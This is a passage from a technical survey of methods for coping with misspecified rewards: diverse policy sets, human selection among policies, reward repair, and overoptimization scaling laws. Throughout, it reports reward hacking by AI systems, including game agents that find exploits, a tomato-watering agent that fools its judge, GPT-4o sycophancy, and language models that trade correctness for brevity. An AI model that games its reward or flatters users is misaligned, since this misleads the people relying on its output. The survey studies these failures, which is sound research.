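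In four of six simulated tasks, AutoQD did better than all five competing methods, including SMERL, on every measure of quality and diversity. It did less well in the other two. For the cheetah, it found many new but slow policies that slid forward with subtle joint movements. For a two-legged walker, it overemphasized the feet and missed gaits that fully lift the legs. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also changed the friction and the robot's mass in another walking task, again without changing the reward, and AutoQD's best policy performed better overall than its competitors' best.

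### Policies that repel each other

Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, do without a threshold. They start from this objective for a set of policies:

Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢ · fⱼ) · exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / ℓ²)

The first sum runs over all policies and the second over all pairs. The proxy value of policy i is fᵢ, bᵢ describes its behaviour with a few recorded features, and ℓ sets the range of the repulsion. Two policies reduce the total most when both have high proxy values and behave alike.

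This objective can reward failure. If policy k improves slightly, the total changes at the rate

1 − ½ · Σ √(fᵢ / fₖ) · exp(−‖bᵢ − bₖ‖² / ℓ²), summed over all other policies i.

For four identical policies, the rate is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5, so each could raise the total by scoring worse. Hedayatian and colleagues found that this incentive led policies into degenerate behaviour that they couldn't easily recover from. Their algorithm, RePPO, therefore always gives the proxy reward its full weight and uses only the formula's repulsion term.

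The experiments trained 32 policies for each of four simulated bodies and described behaviour by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. RePPO had the best combination of quality and variety on all four, although one competing method matched it on the cheetah. Its policies scored lower on average than independently trained ones, but its best policy came close to the best independent one.

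Before measuring diversity, Hedayatian and colleagues removed every policy that scored below 10% of the best policy's score. For the four-legged ant, they had to raise this threshold to 25%, because policies that stood still with their feet in different positions earned enough reward for staying upright to pass the 10% threshold. Both thresholds are far below α = 0.9, so the remaining policies may include some that nobody would want to use.

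Repulsion can also improve the best score. In the submarine game Seaquest, every independently trained policy patrolled near the sea floor. In four of five runs, RePPO's best policy operated just below the surface and outscored all of them. If a method takes v* from a policy stuck in a poor solution, as the independent Seaquest policies were, v* is too low and the method's threshold is looser than the designer intended.

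In the same paper, Hedayatian and colleagues apply RePPO to language models. For two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Granite-4.1-3B, they trained sets of five versions on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. They described each version's behaviour by its use of Python code, mathematical symbols, text formatting and explicit checks of its own work. They also trained a classifier to identify which version had written a solution, a task where random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

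| Model and training | Correct solutions | Effective number of behaviours | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, independent | 42.3% | 1.04 | 41% |
| Qwen3, RePPO | 41.3% | 1.85 | 82% |
| Granite, independent | 56.0% | 1.03 | 53% |
| Granite, RePPO | 55.0% | 2.57 | 81% |

RePPO's versions kept about 98% of the accuracy of independent training, but Hedayatian and colleagues concede that the versions differed mostly in how they presented solutions, not in how they solved the problems. One Qwen3 version added Python code to its solutions, another wrote itemised lists, and two wrote plain prose. Choosing between versions that differ only in layout gives people little protection if the reward encourages a bad way of reasoning.

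### Collecting exploits on purpose

Agents that hack a reward are useful to game testers. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. The developers want to know if any trick makes scoring too easy. In twenty ordinary training runs, the agents found only two strategies, a snapshot from the left in nine runs and a backhand shot from the right in eleven.

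The RAID method trains agents one after another. An agent gets no reward for a shot within two metres of an earlier agent's average shooting position if the type of shot is the same. In a 48-hour run of 30 agents, each of the first ten found a strategy with a goal rate above 10%, but later agents increasingly failed to. When the developers reviewed the first results, they found that six strategies matched exploits human testers had already discovered. Training for diversity on a flawed reward can therefore fill the set of policies with different exploits.

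Fuchs and colleagues chose a simple rule that testers can understand and adjust. They cite Leon and colleagues' finding that DOMiNO fails to learn diverse behaviour in complex settings and can be unstable, but they didn't run DOMiNO themselves. Their own rule had loopholes. Some agents scored without shooting, and because the software at first recorded only shots, it didn't exclude these strategies for later agents. Another agent shot from two places, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots were more than two metres from its average position, so later agents could still earn rewards for copying those shots.

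DOMiNO has a similar weakness, because ψ is also an average. A delivery robot that tosses a coin to choose between P1 and P2 has ψ = (99, 5, 5), which is about 7 away from the ψ of either policy. DOMiNO therefore counts the coin toss as a third behaviour, although it only repeats the other two. A person who watched the robot for a few days would notice this. People also need to judge what RAID finds, because the method doesn't distinguish exploits from strategies that the game's designers intended, as Fuchs and colleagues point out.

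## Letting people choose after training

A varied set can contain policies that exploit the wrong reward as well as good ones, so the protection it offers depends on which policy the selector picks. Researchers have designed several ways for people to choose but have tested few of them with real people.

### Recognising good behaviour instead of specifying it

To write a reward, an engineer has to think of everything that matters and put a number on each item, whereas someone watching three delivery robots only has to pick the one they would rather have in the building. They can also react to things that nobody recorded, such as scratches on the floor. But this helps only if the policies differ in how much they scratch the floor, and training doesn't make them differ on features that φ omits.

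Picking one of n policies conveys at most log₂ n bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A choice from ten policies conveys at most 3.3 bits, while setting ten reward weights, each to one of ten levels, takes about 33. Choosing a policy is less work than setting the weights because training has already narrowed the options to ten, but the person choosing can't ask for anything outside the set. Repeated choices can convey more information, since three choices, each from ten new policies, can distinguish up to 1,000 cases.

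### Small sets of plans and routes

Ghasemi and colleagues designed their method for users whose preferences are private or hard to model. It maximises the average reward of a set of policies plus λ times the average difference between them. The difference between two policies is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their occupancy measures, dᵢ and dⱼ, which compares each measure with the average of the two. It is 0 when the two policies do the same things equally often, and 1 when they never take the same action in the same state.

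To solve the problem, they use the Frank–Wolfe method, which replaces the objective at each step with a linear approximation. Policy i then has an ordinary reward to maximise, which consists of the known reward plus a bonus for each other policy j, proportional to

log(2dᵢ(s, a) / (dᵢ(s, a) + dⱼ(s, a))).

The bonus is positive where policy i goes more often than policy j and negative where it goes less often. The algorithm finds the best policies for these rewards, moves the current occupancy measures part of the way towards those of the best policies, and repeats. The balance conditions on occupancy measures are linear, so each step is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. In a grid with four rooms, the method took 27 seconds on average, while a more conventional method took 25 minutes and found worse and less varied policies. Ghasemi and colleagues can only prove that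 their method approaches a stationary point, which may not be the best set of policies.

In a larger test, an agent had to cross a grid of nine rooms from one corner to the other. There are six direct routes through the doors, so Ghasemi and colleagues asked for six policies. Raising λ to about 8 made the policies more varied with little loss of reward. Above that, the reward fell sharply, because in some trials a set scored higher overall if it included policies that never reached the goal. With λ = 2, several policies were nearly identical. A set of eight policies at λ = 8 was more varied, but it still contained two pairs that used the same doors, which is unsurprising with only six direct routes. No person chose from any of these sets.

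In *What are my options?*, Brindise, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) present the options as routes on a map. An operator who dislikes a vehicle's planned route, perhaps because it crosses risky terrain, may want to know what other routes are possible and how much reward they would lose. Their method, Diverse Near-Optimal Alternatives, divides the map into square cells, links neighbouring cells into corridors and trains a policy for each corridor.

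During this training, an agent that leaves the corridor earns nothing more, while an agent that reaches the far end earns the value of following the best known policy from there. In use, the agent switches to the best known policy in both cases. Rewards are never negative, so the policy earns at least as much in use as in training, and a policy that meets the threshold α in training also meets it in use. If a corridor fails the threshold, every longer corridor that begins with it fails too, so the search can skip them.

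Brindise and colleagues tested the method on a simulated frozen lake with holes, where the agent slips sideways in 10% of its steps. They found one corridor with α = 0.99 and another with α = 0.9. In 500 runs each, the agent stayed inside the first corridor to its end in 48.6% of runs and inside the second in 72.6%. The second corridor ended well short of the goal, so an operator can't tell from these figures which route is safer overall. But the figures do show that a corridor drawn on a map can be a poor guide to where the agent will go. Brindise and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability of staying inside, which an operator could see alongside the map, but here the bounds were only 34.1% for the first corridor and 26.2% for the second.

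### Choosing one action at a time

A person can choose an action at every step instead of choosing a complete policy. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020), Tang, Modi and colleagues give clinicians a set of nearly equivalent actions for each state of a patient. The proxy is survival, which is easy to measure but leaves out side effects and patients' preferences. If two doses of a drug keep patients alive equally often but the larger one causes severe side effects, the clinician can choose the smaller one.

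Tang and colleagues assume that the clinician always chooses the worst listed action, and require the resulting value to be at least a share 1 − ζ of the best achievable in every state. A margin of ζ = 0.05 corresponds to α = 0.95. Listing every action that achieves at least 95% of the best value if all later actions are optimal would not guarantee this, because losses can compound. If ten choices in a row each lose 5% of the remaining value, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, is left.

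They applied the method to the records of 20,940 intensive care patients with sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. They grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states and the treatments into 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. With ζ = 0.05, half of the states had more than one listed action. If 375 states have at least two actions each, the lists allow at least 2³⁷⁵ complete policies. That is too many for anyone to inspect, but a clinician only has to compare a few actions at a time.

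Some of the lists contained both very high doses of the two treatments and no treatment at all. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that either option led to similar outcomes. The two options are nearly equivalent under the proxy, but a patient's family might strongly prefer one of them.

Tang and colleagues scored policies on a scale from −100, if every patient dies, to 100, if every patient survives. They estimated a value of about 92 for the best policy, 84 to 90 for a policy that mostly chooses at random from the lists, and 73 for the clinicians in the records. They caution that new policies are hard to evaluate from old records. Their guarantee also requires non-negative rewards and an environment in which no state recurs, but the sepsis task has a negative reward for death and states that can recur.

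### Mixing language models after training

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, let users choose a mixture of several proxy rewards after training. They start from one pretrained model and fine-tune a separate copy for each proxy reward. They then average the parameters θ of the copies:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λ_N θ_N, where the shares λ add up to 1.

Any choice of shares gives a new model without further training, so N training runs produce a continuous range of policies. If users know how much weight they put on each proxy reward, they can use those weights as the shares. Otherwise, they can try several mixtures on sample tasks and keep the best.

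Rame and colleagues claim that this reduces reward misspecification, and prove it under two conditions. The true reward must be a weighted average of the proxy rewards, and for every such weighting, one of the averaged models must be optimal. Some choice of shares then gives a model that is optimal under the true reward. The proof follows almost immediately from the conditions, so the claim depends mainly on whether they hold.

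A network's output is not linear in its parameters, so it isn't obvious that averaging parameters should work. If a user tossed a coin between two models, the expected reward would be the average of theirs, as it was for the coin-tossing robot. Rame and colleagues hypothesized that the averaged model does at least as well as the coin toss on every proxy reward, and their experiments supported this. They attribute this result to the shared pretraining, which keeps the copies' parameters close together, and note that it does not hold for networks trained from scratch.

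In one test, they fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-7b to summarise texts, with one reward for completeness and one for factual accuracy. They compared the averaged models with models trained directly on various mixtures of the two rewards. The measure was the area between each method's results and an ideal point, so lower is better:

| Task | Averaged models | Models trained on each mixture |
|---|---|---|
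| Summaries of news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |

The averaged models did about as well with only two training runs, instead of one for each mixture. For image captions, Rame and colleagues also scored the models by measures that aren't weighted averages of the training rewards. Intermediate mixtures still did better than the two original copies, so the method can help somewhat even if the first condition fails.

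These tests used formulas and reward models in place of users. The method also depends on proxy rewards that together cover what people want. If none of the training runs rewarded accuracy, no choice of shares will give it the right weight, and if all the proxies favour the same flaw, mixing them won't remove it.

### How well real people choose

The largest available study with people again involves single actions. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about containing a wildfire. At each step, an AI agent scored the available actions, and the player could pick only from those with scores close to the best, with a parameter ε between 0 and 1 setting how close. At ε = 1 the player could take any action, and near ε = 0 the player had almost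 no choice.

With this help, players scored about 30% higher than people who played alone and over 2% higher than the AI agent. The gain over the agent is small, but it means people can improve on a strong program by choosing among the actions it rates highly.

Like α, ε sets how much proxy value a person may give up in return for more choice. Straitouri and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds the best ε by trying different values and comparing the players' scores. The comparison requires a trustworthy score, which is missing when the reward is wrong.

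*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tests two interfaces for judging whole behaviours, one for comparing pairs and one for comparing groups. Ten people with at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning gave feedback through each interface for 21 minutes, and the agents retrained on it every three minutes. In seven of ten sessions, comparing groups led to policies that scored higher on the true reward. This is weak evidence, because if the interfaces were equally good, the groupwise one would still win at least seven of ten sessions 17% of the time.

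Experts may want to accept only part of a recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied 24 intensive care clinicians who made decisions about real sepsis cases with the help of AI recommendations. The clinicians sometimes ignored or trusted the AI, but often followed some parts of a recommendation and rejected or delayed others. A choice between complete policies may be too coarse for people who work this way, and lists of actions such as those of Tang and colleagues may suit them better.

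None of these studies asked people to choose from a set of complete policies that had all been trained on the same wrong reward. How well people would choose is still unknown, but a simple calculation shows how much their mistakes would hurt performance.

### What a noisy judge gains

Suppose the true values of ten policies have a standard deviation of 1. A judge estimates each value with an independent error, which also has a standard deviation of 1, and picks the policy with the highest estimate. If the values and errors are normally distributed, the estimates have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.414.

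The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.539 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen policy looks 1.539 × 1.414 = 2.18 better than the average policy. Its true value and the judge's error have the same distribution and count equally towards the estimate, so on average each contributes half of that 2.18. The chosen policy's true value is therefore on average 1.09 better than that of the average policy.

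More generally, let σ_v be the standard deviation of the true values, σ_e that of the errors, and cₙ the average maximum of n standard normal draws. Then

apparent gain = cₙ · √(σ_v² + σ_e²)

actual gain = cₙ · σ_v² / √(σ_v² + σ_e²).

For σ_v = σ_e = 1, this gives:

| Policies | Gain with a perfect judge | Apparent gain with a noisy judge | Actual gain with a noisy judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
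| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

The noisy judge gets 71% of the gain a perfect judge would. Judging each of the ten policies four times, with independent errors, would halve σ_e and raise the actual gain to 1.38. Judging forty policies once each would raise it to 1.53 with the same number of judgements, but this requires training thirty more policies, which may be near-duplicates.

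These gains are relative to the average member of the set, but ordinary training would have produced the proxy-best policy. If the proxy is nearly right, that policy may be more than 1.09 above the average, and a selector who relies only on the noisy estimates then does worse than someone who never built a set. The selector can avoid this by also using the proxy. If they expect the proxy-best policy to be better than the others by m, and the policies' values vary as much as the errors in the estimates, it makes sense to switch only to a policy that looks better than the proxy-best one by more than m.

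The actual gain also equals cₙ · ρ · σ_v, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's estimates and the true values. In the example, ρ is 0.71. The same formula applies when a reward model is the judge (see the next section). If ρ is negative, the chosen policy is worse on average than a random one, and the loss grows with the size of the set. With ρ = −0.3, the loss is 0.46 for ten policies and 0.75 for a hundred.

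### What a demonstration can hide

A negative correlation is possible when bad behaviour looks good. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a small test world in which an agent is supposed to water tomatoes. When the agent goes to the sprinkler, the tomatoes look watered even if they are dry. A judge with the same view as the agent would prefer the policy that goes to the sprinkler, and watching it for longer wouldn't help. The users whose thumbs-up ratings contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy were also judging by what they saw, and flattering answers can be pleasant to read. If the judge makes the same mistake as the proxy, choosing from a set of policies can't correct it, as a later section explains.

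Other behaviour is easy to recognise but may be too rare to appear in a short demonstration. Suppose a delivery robot knocks someone over on one day in a hundred. A selector who watches it for 20 days has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing no accident. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the selector would need to watch for 299 days, or nearly 3,000 days for a set of ten such policies. Simulated runs can cover that many days, but someone still has to record collisions as a feature or look for them in the footage.

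The number of situations a selector has to check also depends on where the policies differ. Shihab and colleagues consider an auditor who must identify which of M equally good policies is running. The auditor can name any state and learn exactly what the policy would do there. In their hardest example, the environment sends the agent at random into one of M branches, and each policy acts unusually only in its own branch. A query about one branch therefore confirms or rules out only one policy. After n queries, the auditor's chance of naming the right policy is at most (n + 1)/M. With 1,024 policies, an auditor needs at least 921 queries to be right 90% of the time.

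Naming one of 1,024 policies conveys only 10 bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of policies and roughly doubles the number of queries, so the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of bits. Shihab and colleagues prove this for any set of policies with clearly different occupancy measures, provided that only a few policies deviate from the rest in any one state. If at most b of the M policies deviate in any state, an auditor who makes n queries succeeds with probability at most (nb + 1)/M.

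Without the second condition, auditing can be easy even when there are many policies. The 8×8 grid described earlier has 3,432 shortest routes, but an auditor can identify the right one with 14 queries by asking for the next step, following it and asking again. Each answer rules out many routes. The difficulty therefore comes from differences confined to a few places, rather than from the number of policies.

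With a set of ten policies, the selector already knows which policy is which, but each could still misbehave in a few hidden places. Finding these places is even harder if the selector sees only the actions a policy takes, not their probabilities. Suppose a policy takes a certain action 50% of the time in 63 of 64 suspicious situations, and 54% of the time in the other. Shihab and colleagues estimate that detecting this difference takes on the order of 40,000 observations.

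One proposed remedy is to penalise policies for moving away from a trusted reference policy. A strong enough penalty leaves only policies that behave almost identically, which makes auditing easy but removes the variety that a policy set is supposed to provide. A designer who already has a fully trusted optimal policy also has little need for a set.

### Using the choice to correct the reward

A designer can also use a selector's choice to learn about the true reward and improve the proxy. Suppose the delivery robot's true weights are (1, −x, −y), where x and y are the unknown costs of noise in the east and west offices. P2 is at least as good as P1 if 98 − 10y ≥ 100 − 10x, so a selector who picks P2 reveals that x − y ≥ 0.2. The proxy, which has x = y = 0, violates this condition. But the designer can't tell from this choice that x is 3. To narrow down the weights, the designer can train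 a new set of policies with weights that satisfy the condition and ask the selector to choose again.

People make mistakes, so methods that learn from choices usually treat them as probabilistic. A common model is

Pr(the selector picks policy i) = exp(β ψᵢ · w) / Σⱼ exp(β ψⱼ · w),

where the sum runs over all policies the selector considered and β describes how reliably the selector picks the best one. Bayes' rule then turns each choice into updated probabilities for the weights w.

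The sum in this formula can lead to a wrong inference if the selector didn't look at every policy. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging kept them from noticing a cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

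The same can happen with the delivery robot. Suppose a selector watches only P1 and the slow policy, whose ψ is (93, 1, 1), and picks the slow one because the east office needs quiet. If the designer assumes that the selector also rejected P2, the choice seems to imply that each unit of noise in the west office is at least as bad as losing 0.65 packages, when in fact noise there does no harm.

Freedman and colleagues used simulated people in small grid worlds to measure the effect of a robot's mistakes about which options a person had considered. Many of these mistakes did little harm on average. The worst results came when the robot's assumed options included something better than anything the person had considered, but left out some of the options the person had considered. The person's choice could then be the worst of the assumed options, which led the robot to infer the opposite of what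 the person wanted. The average loss in this case was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list also contained everything the person had considered. A designer who wants to learn from a choice should therefore record which policies the selector watched.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues go further and repair the proxy automatically. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the proxy and learns a correction g to add to it:

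1. Train a policy on the current reward, which at first is the proxy.
2. Show people pairs of runs, one from this policy and one from a reference policy, such as an imitation of human drivers, and ask which run they prefer.
3. Adjust g so that the corrected reward agrees with these preferences, and return to step 1.

Many corrections can explain the same preferences, so the method favours small ones. It keeps g close to zero on pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly. When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the method favours lowering the reward of the worse run over raising that of the better one, because reward hacking usually exploits a reward that is too high somewhere. Both biases fade during training, in case they are wrong for the task.

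Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks that Pan and colleagues had used to study reward hacking: the traffic task where cars block the ramp, pandemic lockdown policy, insulin dosing and the tomato world. In every task, the repaired reward led to a better policy than the reference policy. The method did at least as well as all the alternatives, including learning a reward from preferences alone. After two corrections, it was already well ahead in every task except traffic, where it tied with one competitor. It remained competitive even when the reference policy was random. These results are averages over three training runs. The preferences came from a program that knew the true reward, and they contained some random errors but no systematic bias.

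The method compares the current policy with only one alternative, the reference policy. A diverse policy set could offer more contrasts, and people might notice problems that these two policies don't reveal, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test this. They did test what happens when policies train further on the repaired rewards. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, policies stayed as good or improved. In the insulin task, they eventually got worse, so even a repaired reward can be overoptimized.

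## Overoptimization with one policy and with many

The repaired insulin reward led to worse policies only after long training. Many wrong rewards similarly do most of their damage when an agent gets close to maximizing them. Every policy in a set must get that close to meet the threshold α, so a single policy that stops training earlier may be safer than the whole set. Which is better depends on when the true reward starts to fall and on how much near-optimal policies differ.

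### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski and colleagues explain overoptimization by the path that training takes through the achievable occupancy measures. They assume that training roughly follows steepest ascent, changing the occupancy measure in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first this is the proxy's own direction, and if it is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path reaches the boundary of the achievable set, for example when the policy no longer takes some action at all. The path then turns to follow the boundary, and moving in this new direction may lower the true reward.

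With each turn, the agent gains less proxy reward for the same change in its behaviour. Late in training, it makes large changes for small gains, and these changes are the most likely to lower the true reward.

This suggests a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer is confident that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues prove that moving from policy A to policy B could then lower the true reward if and only if

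(proxy gain) / (distance between the occupancy measures) < sin θ · (length of the proxy reward).

The length leaves out any part of the reward that doesn't affect how policies compare. Training should stop at the first step where the inequality holds. If the gain per unit of change keeps shrinking, no other stopping point on the path has a better worst-case true value.

The same inequality applies to successor features. Moving from P2 to P1 gains the delivery robot 2 packages, and the distance between the two policies' successor features is 14.3. Since the proxy weights have length 1, the ratio of gain to distance is 0.14, the sine of 8 degrees. Pursuing the last two packages is therefore risky unless the designer is sure that the proxy is within 8 degrees of the true reward. In the example, the angle between the proxy and the true reward is 72 degrees.

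In the small worlds where Karwowski and colleagues had measured overoptimization, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle could fall. A designer who sets θ too low may get as much overoptimization as with ordinary training. Early stopping also can't find policies that lie off the training path. The proxy alone determines that path, and the robot's proxy doesn't distinguish the east office from the west one, so training may never pass near P2.

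### Overoptimization curves for language models

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for people, and smaller proxy models learned from its judgements. Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score. They measured how far the language model had moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the new model is than the old one to give its answers. With d as the square root of this divergence, two formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

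reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

best-of-n sampling: d · (a − b · d)

Best-of-n sampling means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Its curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. The constants a and b differ between the two methods and change smoothly with the size of the proxy model. Larger language models gained less from optimization but overoptimized by about the same amount. A penalty on the KL divergence raised the proxy score for a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score.

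Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds it in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. The reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. Wang and colleagues attribute the downturn to strong optimization pushing a model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the data behind its reward, where the reward is least reliable.

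If so, more data should allow more optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much more. They consider answers whose true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Here K is the maximum KL divergence allowed between the policy and its starting point, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K holds because a policy can't concentrate on the very best answers without moving far from where it started. The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which 2pM are relevant on average. The data contain no information about the rest, so the policy can't do better in expectation than the best of these.

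Because of the logarithm, more data raises the limit only slowly. With p = 1, the limit is 3.9σ for a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ for a million. Once K exceeds about log(pM), further optimization can't raise the limit and risks overoptimization. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. But their labels contained only random errors, so the test didn't cover a bias shared by all the labels, which more data doesn't remove.

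Rewards that are each reasonable can also combine into a bad proxy. In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026), language models earned one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. A small model trained on the sum of the two rewards answered 1 when asked for the remainder of 46⁹²⁵ divided by 21, which is wrong. A larger model, Qwen3-4B, solved only 22% of problems in at least one of four attempts. When Li and colleagues rewarded brevity only in correct answers, the share of problems solved rose to 58%, and the answers were still 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone.

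A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose a careless policy always gives a short answer and is right 10% of the time, while a careful policy is right 91% of the time and short 10% of the time. If the reward is one point for a correct answer and one point for a short answer, the careless policy earns 1.10 on average and the careful one 1.01. In the simulations of Li and colleagues, training first moved towards the careful policy and then away from it. Giving brevity less weight delayed the collapse of their language models but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another.

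### When a proxy can't mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe no matter how hard an agent optimises it. They call two rewards hackable on a collection of policies if the rewards rank some pair of those policies in strictly opposite order, and unhackable otherwise. A trivial reward, which gives every policy the same value, is unhackable with any other reward.

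For example, a robot may clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values the three rooms equally. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable with the owner's reward, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. Leaving details out of a reward is safe here only if the omitted details together matter no more than any single detail that remains.

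These robots don't randomise. For policies that may randomise freely, Skalse and colleagues prove that two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is linear in its occupancy measure. A policy that takes every action with positive probability can change its occupancy measure slightly in every direction open to policies. Unless the two rewards rank all policies identically, one of these small changes raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

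Skalse and colleagues obtain the same result for the set of all policies within ε of the best proxy value. However small ε is, this set still contains policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving it. The threshold α therefore can't by itself make a proxy safe to optimise.

A policy set is finite, though, and the theorem doesn't cover finite sets. For any reward and any finite set in which at least two policies differ in what they visit, there is another non-trivial reward that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair. Under the delivery robot's true weights (1, −3, 0), P1, P2 and P3 are worth 70, 98 and 80. Under (1, −1, 0), they are worth 90, 98 and 90. The second reward ties P1 and P3 but reverses no pair, so the two rewards are unhackable on this set.

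This no longer holds if the robot can randomise. A robot that follows P2 one day in ten and P1 otherwise is worth 90.8 under (1, −1, 0), which is more than P3, but 72.8 under the true weights, which is less than P3. The exception for finite sets is also narrow. The forum post *defining and characterising reward hacking* attributes it essentially to small perturbations of a reward, like the one that produced the tie, and the engineer's proxy is not guaranteed to be one of these harmless cases.

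A policy set would be unnecessary if the proxy and the true reward were unhackable on it, meaning that they never rank two members in opposite order. If one member then had the highest proxy value, no other member would have a higher true value, so the designer could keep that policy and discard the rest. A set protects against a wrong reward only when the rewards are hackable on it and the selector uses something other than the proxy.

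### Near-optimal policies are where the proxy is pushed hardest

Suppose a policy that reaches a share x of the best proxy value has a true value of x(1.4 − x). This curve has the same shape as the one for best-of-n sampling.

| Proxy share x | True value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 |

The true value peaks at x = 0.7. With α = 0.9, every member of the set has a true value between 0.40 and 0.45, so even a perfect selector can't get more than 0.45, which a policy with half the best proxy value also achieves. If optimization of a single policy stops at the peak, that policy is better than any member of the set. The set can include such a policy only if α is 0.7 or lower.

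How bad this is depends on what the curve describes. If it shows the highest true value that any policy with proxy share x can have, then the proxy and the true reward conflict near the top, and keeping a variety of policies doesn't help. But the curve might show only what ordinary training produces, while other policies with the same proxy share do better. In the delivery robot example, ordinary training finds P1, although P2 is far better at nearly the same proxy value.

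In the second case, variety can make up for the loss. Suppose ten policies at x = 0.9 have true values that are normally distributed around 0.45 with standard deviation s. A perfect judge's choice has an average true value of 0.45 + 1.54s, which exceeds 0.49 if s is above 0.026. For the noisy judge described earlier, whose errors vary as much as the true values, the average is 0.45 + 1.09s, which exceeds 0.49 if s is above 0.037. If ten policies at x = 0.7 vary just as much, choosing among them yields 0.04 more on average. Stopping early and choosing from a varied set are separate protections, so a designer can use both.

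As a side effect, training for diversity tends to push each policy's proxy value down to the threshold. This wasted packages for the delivery robot, but it helps on this curve, where it moves policies from x = 1 to x = 0.9 and raises their true value from 0.40 to 0.45.

In Li and colleagues' simplified model of a careful and a careless policy, the near-optimality threshold keeps the careful one. The best proxy value is 1.10, so α = 0.9 requires a value of at least 0.99, and the careful policy has 1.01. On harder problems, where careful answers are right only 73% of the time, the careful policy's proxy value falls to 0.83 and the threshold excludes it. The threshold is therefore least reliable on tasks where careful work often fails.

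### Choosing by the proxy adds more pressure

If the selector uses the proxy to choose among the members, the choice is a further round of optimisation. Best-of-n sampling gives a way to measure it. Rank all possible answers by their proxy score, on a scale from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best, so that the original policy's answers spread evenly over the scale. The best of n answers then has density n · uⁿ⁻¹. Its KL divergence from the original is the average of log(n · uⁿ⁻¹) under this density. The average of log u is −1/n, so

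KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Ties between answers can only make the shift in the distribution smaller. Without ties, the shift is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) for n = 10, and 3.62 nats for n = 100. Aouad and colleagues prove a limit under which a choice that shifts the distribution by 1.40 nats can raise the true value by at most √2.80 = 1.67 standard deviations. The perfect judge's gain of 1.54 from ten policies is close to this limit. Choosing by the proxy shifts the distribution by the same 1.40 nats but may leave the true value unchanged or even lower it.

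Suppose true value follows the curve x(1.4 − x), and a training method produces policies with proxy shares spread evenly between 0.9 and 1. Selecting by the proxy is then worse than drawing a policy at random. A random draw has an average true value of 0.427, while the best of ten by the proxy averages 0.405. An informed selector's choice from the same ten averages 0.446.

### Limiting how far one policy goes

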